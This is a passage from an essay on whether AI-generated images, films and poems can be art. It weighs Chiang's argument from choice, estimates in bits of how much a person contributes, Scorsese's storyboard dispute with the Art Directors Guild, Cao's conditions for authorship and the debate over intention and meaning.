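Carroll's defence doesn't automatically extend to generated work, because it depends on makers choosing the structure of a film or song to suit an audience. Someone who prompts for "a catchy chorus" has chosen the aim, but the structure comes largely from patterns in earlier songwriters' work. Nannicelli's term "mass AI-art", used in "Mass AI-Art: A Moderately Skeptical Perspective" (*Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, 2025), reflects this difference. Vlaad explains that Nannicelli took the word "mass" from Carroll but used it to mean that an untrained person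 can easily make the work, rather than that an untrained audience can easily take it in.

Nannicelli's scepticism is moderate because he leaves out models that artists build for themselves and allows that some generated images could be artworks. Even if he is right that the rest are not art, mass AI-art and content are different things. Suppose someone with no training generates a picture of a friend's late dog asleep on the moon and sends it to the friend. The picture fits Nannicelli's description of mass AI-art, but it isn't content, because no other picture could replace it, it wasn't made to fill a slot, and it was meant for one particular person.

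### Slop

"Slop" is food waste that farmers feed to pigs. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025 and defines its new sense as low-quality digital content that people usually produce in quantity with AI. The word is much narrower than "content", because a masterpiece can be content but slop is bad by definition. Calling something slop also implies that somebody made it carelessly, in bulk and with a machine. A stock photograph of a handshake is content but not slop, while a thousand near-identical generated videos that one account posts to collect views are both.

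The definition leaves open whether a single work can be slop. A generated picture that somebody made once, with care, and that turned out badly is just a bad picture. Helliwell, whose article on AI as an artistic medium argues that it may amount to a new art form, reserves "slop" for generic material meant to catch attention, and treats work presented as art separately. That is a sensible rule for an editor, but many people use the word for anything generated, and so call a work low quality as soon as they learn that a model was involved. The critic who found "nothing beneath the slop" in *The Everhalls* did argue that the film lacked a vision, but the word "slop" already implied that it was bad.

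The abundance of slop is also poor evidence about whether generated work can be art. An essay on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds cites Sturgeon's law, the old joke that 90 per cent of everything is crud, and says that most of what people scribble or sculpt in schools and studios is bad too. The comparison supports the view that generated work can be art even if most of it is bad, but it doesn't show that the share of bad work is the same. That share may be far higher for generated work, because a model produces a picture in seconds.

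### Scorsese and the storyboards

On 2 June 2026 the image-model company Black Forest Labs announced that Scorsese had become its adviser. Far Out's *Art Directors Guild condemn Martin Scorsese for AI partnership* reported that he had signed on the year before. He uses the company's model, FLUX, for storyboards, the pictures that show a crew what the director wants in each shot.

In a statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema* page, Scorsese said that he had drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and had always struggled to convey what he saw in his head. With FLUX, he could share it with the production designer, art designer and cinematographer "for them to build on". He had tried FLUX on a scene and moved faster "without sacrificing quality or craft". TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) reported that he also said in a promotional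 video that FLUX would mean "less wear and tear on the crew". It added that he met Black Forest Labs through an investment firm that his manager had co-founded, so he was not an impartial source.

The Art Directors Guild, the union that negotiates for storyboard artists according to Outlook India's *Art Directors Guild Lashes Out at Martin Scorsese for AI Promotion*, replied a week later. Its statement, published in full in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" behind his best-known films. The guild said that visualizing a film is its members' job, and that models like FLUX work only by taking in large amounts of copyrighted work, "likely scraped from the internet" without consent or payment. The concept artist Karla Ortiz made the same point about storyboard artists'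 drawings in Newswav's *Martin Scorsese sparks backlash after partnering with AI company*. Both said "likely", and neither gave evidence of what FLUX had trained on.

Scorsese's team then arranged a private call with the guild's president, Dina Lipton. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026) cites press reports that the talks had stalled by early July and that a planned second meeting had not taken place.

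Scorsese's two positions seem compatible. In his 2021 essay he attacked companies that treat finished films as interchangeable, and wrote that the latest technical tools "don't make the movie for you", because the director's choices do. In 2026 he was using a tool to plan a film, which would still be an assisted work, and the audience would never see the tool's output. His storyboards aren't content by the three tests, because he wants a particular image of a particular scene and its purpose is for the crew to take it in.

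The tension is in how Scorsese regards other people's work. In his statement, he describes a storyboard as a way to convey his idea to the crew, and on that view a faster method is better. The guild describes storyboarding as a collaboration, in which the artist may see something in the scene that the director hadn't. If the guild is right, a director who replaces the artist with a model loses something, and has judged a colleague's contribution replaceable, much as streaming companies judged films. This matters less for Scorsese, who has always made his own storyboards, than for the directors who will follow his advice.

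The training data is a harder problem for him. If FLUX learned from scraped drawings, its makers treated them as interchangeable supply, with no interest in who drew them or why. Scorsese objected to media companies treating cinema in much the same way.

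## How much of the work did a person choose?

Scorsese holds that the director's choices make the film, whatever the tools. But in generated work a model supplies most of what the audience sees, which raises the question of how much the person chose. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known argument that the person chooses too little for the work to be art, in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024).

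### Chiang's argument

Chiang starts from the generalization that art "results from making a lot of choices". A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a 10,000-word story involves roughly 10,000 choices. Someone who writes a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the model has to fill in the rest. It can take an average of what other writers have done, which Chiang calls the least interesting choices possible and blames for the blandness of generated prose. If the user asks it to imitate a particular writer's style instead, the story is derivative.

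Most of the choices the person doesn't make are small, but Chiang argues that they matter even if the person had the idea. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if every sentence were replaced with another that meant the same. He writes that strangers often offer novelists an idea in return for half the proceeds, as if composing the sentences were only a nuisance. In his view, art needs choices at every scale, and the artistry lies in how the large and small ones fit together.

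This is also how he connects choice with effort. AI companies in effect promise "all inspiration and no perspiration", and Chiang thinks nobody can easily separate the two, because making the small choices is much of the work. About writing he goes further, and says that no text deserves a reader's attention unless its writer put effort into it. Effort doesn't guarantee that the text is any good. (He also argues that models do not communicate, but that is a point about meaning and doesn't depend on counting choices.)

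Chiang concedes that someone could deserve to be called an artist for using an image generator that took tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gave very fine control. He thinks the film director Bennett Miller came close with DALL-E 2, by writing detailed prompts and having the model revise the results repeatedly. But Miller couldn't get comparable pictures from later versions, so Chiang compares him to someone who has hacked a basic drawing program into behaving like a professional one. He doubts that companies will build tools that demand months of work, because few customers want them. He finds it hard to imagine such a tool for novels, since the user might have to type 100,000 words of prompts to get a different 100,000 words back.

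### The same argument in bits

Counting each word as one choice is crude, because a writer who has typed "once upon a" hardly chooses "time". Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, has a finer unit called the bit. One bit is the amount of choice in picking between two equally likely options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the one picked, and picking one of N takes log2(N) bits.

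Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how much choice English leaves a writer by having people guess the next letter of a text. His estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits a letter for passages of 100 letters, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009), and later researchers who had people bet on the next letter got 1.25 to 1.35. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses a round figure of one bit. A letter drawn at random from the alphabet would take 4.7 bits, so the patterns of English largely determine each letter before the writer chooses it.

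If a word has five letters and each letter carries one bit, a 100-word prompt carries about 500 bits and a 10,000-word story about 50,000, so the prompt accounts for at most 1 per cent of the story. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They match Chiang's ratio because both calculations scale with the number of words. Chiang attributes the remaining 99 per cent to an average, but most of it comes from the software's random draws, which nobody chose either.

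Selection can also be measured in bits and added to the same total. Miller picked 20 pictures from more than 100,000, by Chiang's count. If he took the best from each batch of 5,000, each pick was worth log2(5,000), or about 12 bits, and all 20 were worth about 250. Business Insider India's *'Moneyball' director Bennett Miller's AI art is on display now* (2023) gives a smaller figure for his New York exhibition, more than 20,000 images for 20 prints, or about 10 bits each. The difference hardly affects the result, because doubling the number of images adds only one bit to each pick.

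Miller's choice of one picture from 5,000 counts as twelve bits, the same as two and a half words of prompt. That is strangely low for looking through so many pictures, because bits measure only how far a decision narrows the possibilities. His pick would score the same if he had made it at random. The total also leaves out his repeated revisions, though each one was a further decision about the same picture. Nor do bits measure how much a choice matters. Deciding that the detective did it takes a few bits and can change every page of a thriller, while a page of random letters scores higher than a page of poetry.

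The rate of one bit a letter is uncertain too. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play Shannon's guessing game on passages of up to about 10,000 characters. Ordinary web text kept getting more predictable as the models saw more of it, though poems stayed harder to predict. If the story averages half a bit a letter, it holds 25,000 bits and the prompt's share rises to 2 per cent, which is still too small to answer Chiang.

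Some researchers have tried to measure the person's share directly. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask a model how surprising a text is, in bits, without the person's input and then with it:

human share = (bits without the input − bits with the input) ÷ bits without the input

One way to measure a person's share of an AI-assisted text is to calculate how much of the text's information their prompt accounts for. If a poem holds 1,000 bits on its own and 840 once the model has seen the prompt, the prompt accounts for 160 bits and the person's share is 16 per cent. Researchers had models polish existing poems, news stories and abstracts, or write new ones from a summary or a title, and the score fell as the input shrank. People who compared pairs of these cases agreed with the measure's ranking about 96 per cent of the time,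 but the researchers had left out pairs with close scores. In logs of real chats, one editing job scored 92.86 per cent human and one creative-writing request scored 16.14 per cent.

The measure works for text and only counts what went into the prompt. Xie and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure creativity and that selecting and editing the output may also be significant contributions. The measure would also give a very high human share to someone who pastes in another poet's work and asks for a polish.

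### What filmmakers did in 2026

Chiang's example of a typical user is someone who types a line about a knight fighting a dragon. Some filmmakers now work very differently. Kévin Mendiboure had the idea for his short film *Catacombs* for ten years, but it had seemed impossible to make. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that he made it alone in 242 hours, or about four and a half minutes per generated shot. That is enough time to watch a clip, decide what is wrong with it and reword the prompt. But the average doesn't show how much of the time he spent writing, editing or waiting for the software.

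Other makers report similar work. In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026), the director David Bianchi says a team of four needed 1,200 generations to make a clip of three minutes and 38 seconds. A filmmaker who posts as van gogh pretzel 1998 gives figures in *Next Floor* for a remake of a Denis Villeneuve short.

| Work | Generations | Hours | Minutes per generation |
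|---|---|---|---|
| *Catacombs* | 3,229 | 242 | 4.5 |
| Bianchi's clip | 1,200 | over 200, across four people | 10 |
| *Next Floor* | almost 1,000 | about 120 | 7 |

These totals appear to come from the makers, who have a reason to stress how hard they worked. Bianchi offered his to "dispel the notion that producing AI cinema is easy". But the totals agree well enough to suggest that people who make films this way spend minutes on each generation.

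According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, a team of 15 produced 16,181 generations to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy film. That is about 64 tries a shot, and choosing one of 64 supplies six bits of information. The prompts often ran to about 3,000 words and covered the camera, the lens, the lighting and instructions such as "no floating props". A prompt of that length could supply 15,000 bits, although the team used prefixes for style and lighting, and wording that repeats from one prompt to the next adds no information.

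Chiang doubted that companies would build tools for people who want to work this hard, and that forecast looks wrong for film. Higgsfield, which made *Hell Grind* to advertise its platform, now sells a tool with extra controls for keeping characters consistent between shots. Chiang never said that thousands of decisions lead to a good result, and the film doesn't prove that they do, since Creative Bloq found the trailer very camp.

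A person's share rises in several other ways that a count of prompts misses:

- **Shot-by-shot direction.** Someone who prompts for a whole film leaves the model to decide what each shot shows. Someone who prompts for each shot decides that, and also how one shot leads to the next.
- **Reference images.** A picture supplied with the prompt can fix a face or a composition that words would barely describe. If the person drew it, as Leckie did for *Even After (Prelude)*, those choices are the person's own. If it came from a web search, they are mostly somebody else's. The maker of *Next Floor* filmed performances at home and used them to drive the characters' expressions, so a raised eyebrow on screen can be a human decision.
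- **Editing.** A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, and so about 65,000 ways to choose where it starts and ends. One such cut is worth 16 bits, more than Miller's choice from 5,000 pictures.

Writers make equivalent choices when they accept, change or refuse a model's suggestions. *Nonslop* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied these small decisions, although they largely determine how much influence the model has. The tool's design also matters. *Constella* (2025) describes a program for inventing characters that would not generate the central character and supplied only a few attributes for the others. Its designers found that these limits could keep writers from handing over every decision. They propose such limits as a remedy for what other researchers have called "the dearth of the author", meaning large amounts of text in which an author decided very little.

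### Works that needed few choices

Miller doesn't want the fine control that Chiang asks for. In Jebb's *By ‘giving space’ to generative AI, Hollywood director Bennett Miller is creating* (2025), Miller says that forcing the model to follow a description as literally as possible means "strangling the medium". He compares the work to directing, where he wants actors and designers to surprise him while he keeps in mind what the film has to add up to. The London artist David Sheldrick used a model to blend pairs of old colour slides. The pairs he chose himself gave repetitive results, and the pictures improved when he let the computer pair the slides at random.

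Artists were giving up control over their work long before image models existed. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2024) lists a Dada collage whose maker dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell, Salvador Dalí's lithographs splattered by ink-filled bullets, and texts that John Cage composed by chance. Marcel Duchamp's bottle rack is a more extreme case. If he had picked it from a million manufactured goods, his choice would contain about 20 bits of information, the same as a four-word prompt.

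Someone defending Chiang could answer that these artists chose chance on purpose, and that gravity doesn't add anyone's style, whereas a model fills in what a person leaves undecided with patterns from other people's pictures. That is a good reply about the collage, but it doesn't work for the bottle rack, which was entirely designed by another person. Duchamp chose to present it as art, and that choice was the whole point of the work. A handful of choices can therefore be enough when the work is about those choices. This defence works for *The Electrician*, which was used to prank photography judges, but not for a generated sunset that somebody posts because it is pretty.

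Wong also objects that effort is not the same as merit. The French art establishment mocked Manet and Monet because their canvases took less labour than academic painting, and nobody now thinks less of their paintings for it. The objection is partly unfair to Chiang, who wrote that art doesn't have to involve tedium and that effort guarantees nothing. But he did say that worthwhile writing can't exist without effort, and works made quickly by chance are evidence against extending that rule to art. He could reply that the artist's effort went into years of thinking beforehand, but someone who types one good prompt after thirty years of looking at pictures could say the same.

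A haiku is a problem for the raw count too. It has about a dozen words, or 60 bits, far fewer than a 100-word prompt, and people don't think less of it for being short. But the poet chose every word, which suggests that Chiang's argument works better as a claim about what share of the choices a person made than about how many they made. Wong makes fun of the idea of a required ratio of decisions to canvas size, and he is right that nobody could say where to set it. A very low share can still be a good reason to ask what the person contributed.

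### Photography

Photography would also fail a test based on how much of the work a person chose, because a photographer doesn't place each leaf on a tree. Critics used this against photography almost from the start. In his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, the poet Charles Baudelaire called it the refuge of failed painters who lacked talent or were too lazy to finish their studies. He wanted it to be a humble servant of the arts and sciences, like printing or shorthand.

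The philosopher Roger Scruton made a more careful case in his 1981 essay "Photography and Representation". He argued that a painting shows its subject as the painter thought of it, and every detail can express that thought. An ideal photograph shows whatever was in front of the lens, and the causal process that produces it leaves nearly every detail outside the photographer's control. Scruton concluded that photography, as such, is not a representational art, and that a photographer who takes control of the details by altering the picture has started to paint. Chiang's argument about prompts is very similar, with a model in place of the lens.

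In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court considered whether a photograph can have an author. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed thousands of copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction with no author. The Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and brought out the expression he wanted. It did not decide whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such choices, would also qualify for copyright.

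Plenty of new devices never became an artistic medium, so this history doesn't prove that critics of AI art will look foolish too, though people often cite it as proof. Chiang accepts that photography's early critics were wrong, and explains that people took time to notice how many choices a camera offers. He doesn't think a prompt of a few hundred words offers a similar range of choices that people have yet to notice. One difference that supports him is that a photographer can learn to predict the effect of moving the camera a step to the left, while changing a word in a prompt may also change things the person wanted to keep. The model also draws on other people's pictures to fill in what the prompter didn't specify, whereas the details a photographer doesn't choose come from the scene.

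Sarony's case is still a useful precedent for jurors because he won by identifying what he had done in one particular picture, and the court did not have to approve of cameras in general. Copyright offices now assess prompts in a similar way, but a jury can ask how much of a work a person chose without relying on the law.

### Whose reasons shaped the work

Perhaps authorship depends on who had the idea. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with two digital artists, each with 22 years' experience, who both said that whoever has the concept is the author. One had made a piece in which visitors destroyed a violin at the artist's invitation, but did not regard the visitors as the piece's owners. The other pointed out that Michelangelo used apprentices on the Sistine Chapel ceiling.

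The team then designed ArtSplit, a mock tool that divides the credit for an image between artist and AI. An artist who wrote a prompt and corrected the result by hand got 45 per cent. An artist who wrote a prompt, uploaded reference images and accepted the result unchanged got 55 per cent. The designers had made up the percentages to provoke discussion, and they concluded that measuring contributions doesn't fit how artists think about intent. Two interviews are weak evidence for a claim about artists in general, but the scores show that a formula that assigns points to kinds of action can give more credit to an artist who accepts the result than to one who corrects it by hand.

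The two artists hold almost the opposite view to the one Chiang illustrates with a stranger who wants half the money for an idea. Each view is probably right about a different sort of work. An audience gets most of the value of the violin piece from its concept, while a reader gets most of the value of a thriller from its sentences. Anyone judging a work has to know which sort it is before deciding whether an idea is enough.

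Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shaped the work as it developed. Cao rejects simpler tests, including the amount of handwork, the degree of automation, the source of the first idea and the right to make the final selection. One person can write dozens of prompts and pick the best result while only reacting to what the system offers, whereas another can leave nearly all the execution to the model and still decide the theme, the structure and the standard that every result has to meet.

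The idea comes from "meaningful human control", a standard that philosophers worked out for automated systems. It requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and it requires some identifiable person to understand the system and their own role well enough to answer for what happens. Cao thinks this needs adapting for art, because artists often don't know their reasons at the start. Collingwood would have agreed. Cao therefore sets four conditions:

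1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what the model returns.
2. The person considers those changes and accepts or rejects them, and doesn't simply drift along with the outputs.
3. The changes make a difference to what happens next.
4. The person can refuse the system's usual results and take the work in a direction it didn't offer.

In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, but the model's default style may have determined everything else about the picture, even if the user tries again several times. Systems that learn their users' tastes can make this worse by offering more of what a person liked before, until old preferences replace new judgments.

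Cao's third condition is that a reason counts only if it changed something at the time. This answers the objection that people can invent reasons afterwards, as when a filmmaker gets a lucky shot and says it was planned. A director who says the film was always about loneliness should be able to point to attractive shots that were cut because they didn't convey loneliness.

These conditions handle the difficult cases better than counting does. Miller seems to pass, and so does Duchamp, who made only one decision but had a reason for it. Someone who generates 3,000 pictures and waits for a pretty one fails, however many hours it took. The conditions could be too strict for artists who work by instinct, but Cao accepts a wordless sense that "something is wrong here" if it shows consistently in what the person rejects and revises. The main weakness is practical, since nobody has tested the conditions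 as a measure. Cao also admits that an articulate maker could explain a work well without having controlled much of it, so a judge needs evidence from the time of making as well as an interview.

### What to ask, and what to ask for

The questions below are based on some that Cao suggests makers ask themselves. For each, a kind of record could support or undermine the answer.

| Question to the maker | Record that bears on it |
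|---|---|
| What did you have before the first prompt? | Dated scripts, drafts, sketches and reference images |
| Which impressive results did you reject, and why? | The rejected outputs |
| What did the model return that changed your plan? | Prompts and versions from before and after the change |
| Which parts did you leave as the model made them? | Project files with the separate layers |
| Would a stranger with a similar prompt get almost the same work? | A fresh run of the prompt |

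General questions get general answers, so it is better to ask about two or three prominent features of the work. For *The Everhalls*, a juror could ask why the wizard gives up his light and what the scene looked like in earlier versions.

The order of a person's prompts and rejected outputs is better evidence of how much they chose than the number of attempts. If the attempts move towards something, or change direction after an unexpected output, the person was directing the work. If the four-hundredth attempt is no closer to a goal than the first, the person was probably hoping for a lucky result. Some production software already stores this kind of history. Genvid's *From Screenplay to Screen*, a sales page, describes a log of the models and prompts used for each image and the name of whoever approved it.

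A maker can fake records, since a model can produce plausible rejected versions in an afternoon, but dated files that match the project and the maker's answers are harder to fake. Missing records are weak evidence of anything, because many people delete their failures. A jury that wants to see records should ask for them in its call for entries.

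## Does anyone mean something by the work?

Many critics of generated work care less about how much a person chose than about whether anyone was trying to communicate. A filmmaker can document many choices by keeping every prompt and rejected shot, and still have nothing to say. Some of these critics think nobody is trying to communicate through generated work, so none of it can be art.

### The argument from intention

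The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A work of art communicates something its maker meant.
2. A model means nothing by what it produces.
3. So what a model produces is not art.

The philosopher Derek Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art* (2026), accepts that a model can make beautiful things, and that someone who looks at a painting only for its beauty may not care who made it. But he thinks art also connects people to another mind, an artist who deliberately created a meaning. In his view, a human artist has something at stake in each decision and a model doesn't. He expects that if people with some expertise ranked a generated Agatha Christie novel, Vivaldi concerto and Titian against real ones, the generated works would do about as well, so better models would not weaken his argument.

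Chiang writes that language is a system of communication and so requires an intention to communicate. Anyone can get ChatGPT to produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. A dog or a baby can communicate that it is happy without using any words. Chiang concludes that a chatbot is not using language at all, and he compares its sentences to the dark spots on a butterfly's wings, which birds mistake for the eyes of a predator. He thinks novels, paintings and films are also acts of communication, and that they are new because a particular person is communicating.

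Matravers asks for more than Chiang does, namely that the maker have something at stake. A shopping list meets Chiang's requirement, because somebody meant it, but its writer has little at stake. An illustrator who produces a competent book cover on deadline may also have little at stake, and the cover can still be art in the classifying sense. Having something at stake helps more to explain why people care about some works than to decide which works are art.

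Neither version of the argument quite establishes its conclusion, because someone other than the model may have meant something by the work. The argument also needs the premise that nobody else did, which is false in many cases.

### What a poem means without its author

For eighty years, critics have attacked the idea that a work communicates its maker's meaning. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They reasoned that a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do. If the poem fails, it is no evidence of the poet's intention, and a critic who looks for that intention in letters and diaries is studying the poet instead. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, which only has to work. Beardsley later defined art partly by its maker's aim.

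One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is a stanza in which John Donne contrasts the "moving of th'earth" with the trembling of the heavenly spheres. A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the phrase to mean the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley replied that it must mean an earthquake, because the movement in the poem does harm, frightens people and is over by the time they discuss it. Their reading relies on the words and on what English speakers know, so it would be just as good if nobody knew who wrote the poem.

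Readers can interpret a generated poem in the same way. But Wimsatt and Beardsley accepted that a poem has a maker, whose words come "out of a head, not out of a hat". Software that draws one word after another at random is much like the hat, except that some words are far more likely to be drawn than others.

Beardsley went further in 1970, arguing that a text can have a meaning nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* repeats his example of a misprint, "Jensen argued like a man filled with righteous indigestion", in which a mechanical error produced "indigestion". His opponents answer that this isn't really a text, and that people treat it as one only because it resembles sentences that somebody did mean. They are probably right that words would have no meanings if people had never used them to mean things, but anyone can still understand the misprint.

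On Beardsley's theory, a poem that no one wrote can have a meaning. That doesn't make it art, because his definition of art requires either that the maker had a certain aim or that the work is of a type people usually make with that aim. People who quote the intentional fallacy to defend generated work tend to miss this. The argument is about how to interpret and judge a poem, and doesn't settle what makes something a poem.

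The French critic Roland Barthes, in *The Death of the Author* (1967), seems to offer generated work a better defence. He quotes a sentence from Balzac about a woman's sudden fears and whims, and asks whether the speaker is the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author with his literary ideas, or received wisdom. He answers that nobody can know. A text is "a tissue of citations" from the surrounding culture, a writer can only combine kinds of writing that already exist, and the reader is the one who brings them together. Barthes replaces the author with a "scriptor", who has an enormous dictionary inside him instead of passions.

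Barthes's account of writing is uncannily close to a description of a language model. In his view, readers of a poem that no one wrote lack nothing that readers of other poems have. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, quotes the literary scholar Ted Underwood's joke that a graduate student who had slept from 1982 to 2022 could take language models for a victory of cultural theory.

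In "The Death of the Author", Barthes was telling critics how to read a Balzac story, which had a human author. He also limited his claim to writing that no longer aims "to act directly upon reality". In "The Intentional Fallacy", Wimsatt and Beardsley made a similar exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. Neither essay can therefore be used to defend sending a generated apology.

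The American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the opposite view in their 1982 article "Against Theory". They imagined someone walking along a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave then leaves the next stanza below it. The walker may suspect a hidden author, perhaps a ghost or a living sea. But a walker who decides that the marks are an accident has to conclude that they only look like words. Knapp and Michaels held that a text's meaning "is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". As Katz sums up their 2023 position, chatbot texts are not really texts, and a reader who takes them to mean something is deluded.

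The comparison with waves is poor in one respect, because the sea would almost certainly never leave a stanza, while a model produces them routinely, having learned from stanzas that people meant. Someone who follows a generated recipe and gets a decent cake has plainly understood something. Knapp and Michaels's rule also has trouble with human texts. Katz describes a student who strings together academic-sounding phrases to earn a good grade. The student would not recognize the teacher's best account of what the essay is doing as her own intention.

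Leif Weatherby, a critic interviewed by Robin Manley, objects to the way people respond to each new ability of machines by claiming to do the same thing "more truly". Weatherby thinks falling back on the speaker's intention as the essence of language is an example. The objection is fair against definitions that people adopt only to keep machines out, but it doesn't apply to Knapp and Michaels, who published their rule forty years before ChatGPT.

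Jerrold Levinson, who defined art by its link to earlier art, also proposed a compromise about meaning called hypothetical intentionalism. It holds that a work means whatever a well-informed reader would most reasonably take its author to have intended, given the text, its period and genre, and the author's other works. The author's private intention doesn't settle the meaning. The poet A. E. Housman, for instance, denied that his poem "1887" was ironic, but on this view the poem is ironic if that is the best-supported guess about what he intended.

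A well-informed reader of a poem that no one wrote knows there is no author whose intention they could guess. They can guess at the prompter's intention instead, or invent a person who might have written those words and ask what that person meant. Inventing an author can make a generated poem very rich, but it puts the reader in touch with an imaginary mind, and Matravers wanted a real one. In *Li Shang-yin's 'The Ornamented Zither' as a Test Case for Analytic Theories*, Lin tried hypothetical intentionalism and its main rivals on a single Chinese poem and found grave difficulties with all of them, so a juror shouldn't rely too heavily on any one.

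On balance, meaning doesn't depend on a maker as strictly as the argument requires. A weaker premise looks more secure. In the symposium *Art as the Manifestation of Agency* (Currie and John, 2026), Gregory Currie argues that a picture's appearance connects viewers with personal qualities of its maker, and that this is crucial to their interest in it. A still life of three lemons can show its painter's patience without communicating anything about lemons. This premise also applies to purely instrumental music, which often has no message. But it only gives a reason to value human work, which doesn't prove that other work isn't art.

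### Whose intention?

Four parties could have meant something by a generated work, starting with the people whose writing, pictures or music trained the model. They meant something by their own works, but not by the new one, unless the model reproduces a passage of theirs. Carrigan (2026) posted a model's reply, which describes the model as "language in its averaged chorus" and denies that it can stake anything as people do. Critics can't use the reply as a confession, because if a model means nothing by its words, it means nothing by its denials either.

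The developers of the model have intentions too, but very general ones, such as making it fluent and polite. A piano maker similarly gives an instrument a warm tone without meaning anything by the sonatas people play on it. In *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), Pearson, Dennis and Cheong point out that programmers often can't foresee what a system will produce, and so can't have intended it. They allow that the case may be different for an artist who builds or curates a small model and then prompts it.

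They are equally doubtful about the prompter. The prompt is usually minimal, the person can't picture the result accurately, and some services have a second model rewrite the prompt first. This is a good argument about a first result that somebody posts unchanged, but it assumes that an intention has to come before the words, and often it doesn't. Someone who buys a greeting card didn't write the verse, and Chiang notes that the recipient knows this, but the sender still means something by sending it. A person who reads a generated stanza, finds that it fits what they wanted to tell a friend, and sends it with a note about where it came from is doing much the same thing.

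Human poets don't always start with an intention either. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote Housman's account of drinking a pint of beer at lunch and going for a long walk, during which a line or a whole stanza would come to him with sudden emotion. Housman hadn't planned those lines, but he made them his by keeping them. Someone who prompts an AI for a stanza and keeps it can also mean its words, though they deserve less credit because the stanza didn't come out of their own life and reading, as Housman's did.

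A prompter still can't attach just any meaning to a picture. Beardsley imagined a sculptor who says that a large twisted piece of polished teak symbolizes Human Destiny, though nobody can see it there. Another sculptor could copy the object and label it "Spirit of Palm Beach, 1938". People must be able to find the meaning in the work, or in the work together with how somebody presented it, as with Eldagsen's entry of *The Electrician* in a photography contest.

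### Is having a goal enough?

The remaining candidate is the model. Pearson and colleagues argue that creativity doesn't require conscious intentions, and they don't claim that models have them. The usual reason for requiring them is an example by the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone accidentally knocks paint onto a canvas and makes a beautiful, original picture. People wouldn't call that person creative.

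Pearson and colleagues argue that the spill isn't creative, because it was a fluke. They see creativity as an ability to produce new, surprising and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A clear intention is just one kind of evidence of that ability. Others include repeated success and adapting to obstacles, as when a chatbot changes its approach after a user complains that its story is dull. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it carefully and worked through its difficulties, so readers can be confident that *Wuthering Heights* wasn't an accident.

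They support this with word counts, which show that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in books from about 2017, with a similar rise in news articles. They concede that some writers who used the phrase may have been denying that AI is creative. A bigger problem is that "creative AI" is also a trade name for software that makes pictures and text, so the counts are weak evidence of what people believe.

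Pearson and colleagues' theory weakens one argument that Matravers mentions, which is that models aren't conscious, so they can't be creative, so they can't make art. It doesn't refute the argument from communication, because being able to write good poems is different from meaning something by them, and Pearson and colleagues accept that models lack conscious intentions.

Other philosophers say that intention does not require consciousness. Daniel Dennett held that people can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to anything if doing so is the best way to predict its behaviour, as when a chess player decides that the program wants to trade queens. *Creativity Reconsidered* cites Leonard Dung among those who think a system can have intentions if it is organized around goals. Arleen Salles and colleagues, however, argue that intentional actions come from mental states such as beliefs and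 desires, and that current AI has none. The philosopher Tom McClelland calls the dispute a "dialectical stalemate".

Work on language models divides in a similar way. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the way models calculate meaning relates to the world differently from human language, even when the results look alike. *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that ChatGPT's texts are more than predictions of the next word, based partly on ChatGPT's interpretation of Henry James's ambiguous story "The Figure in the Carpet". Critics have written about that story for more than a century, so a good interpretation may draw heavily on their work.

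A juror can make some progress without resolving this. If having a goal is enough for an intention, a model asked for a love song intends to produce one that suits the request, and perhaps one that moves the listener. A hired songwriter has the same aim, and nobody thinks that professional songs communicate nothing. Granting the model a goal would therefore answer much of the argument from communication, though the song still wouldn't come from anyone in love.

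### Confessions, love songs and honesty

For many people, the real complaint is that no one means anything by the work. They go to songs and poems for contact with another person, and feel deceived when they learn that no one was behind a confession or a love song. In *I Ask AI to Write a Poem for My Lover*, a poem in Rattle about two lovers trying to generate a sonnet, one of them insists that a poem is also the place it came from.

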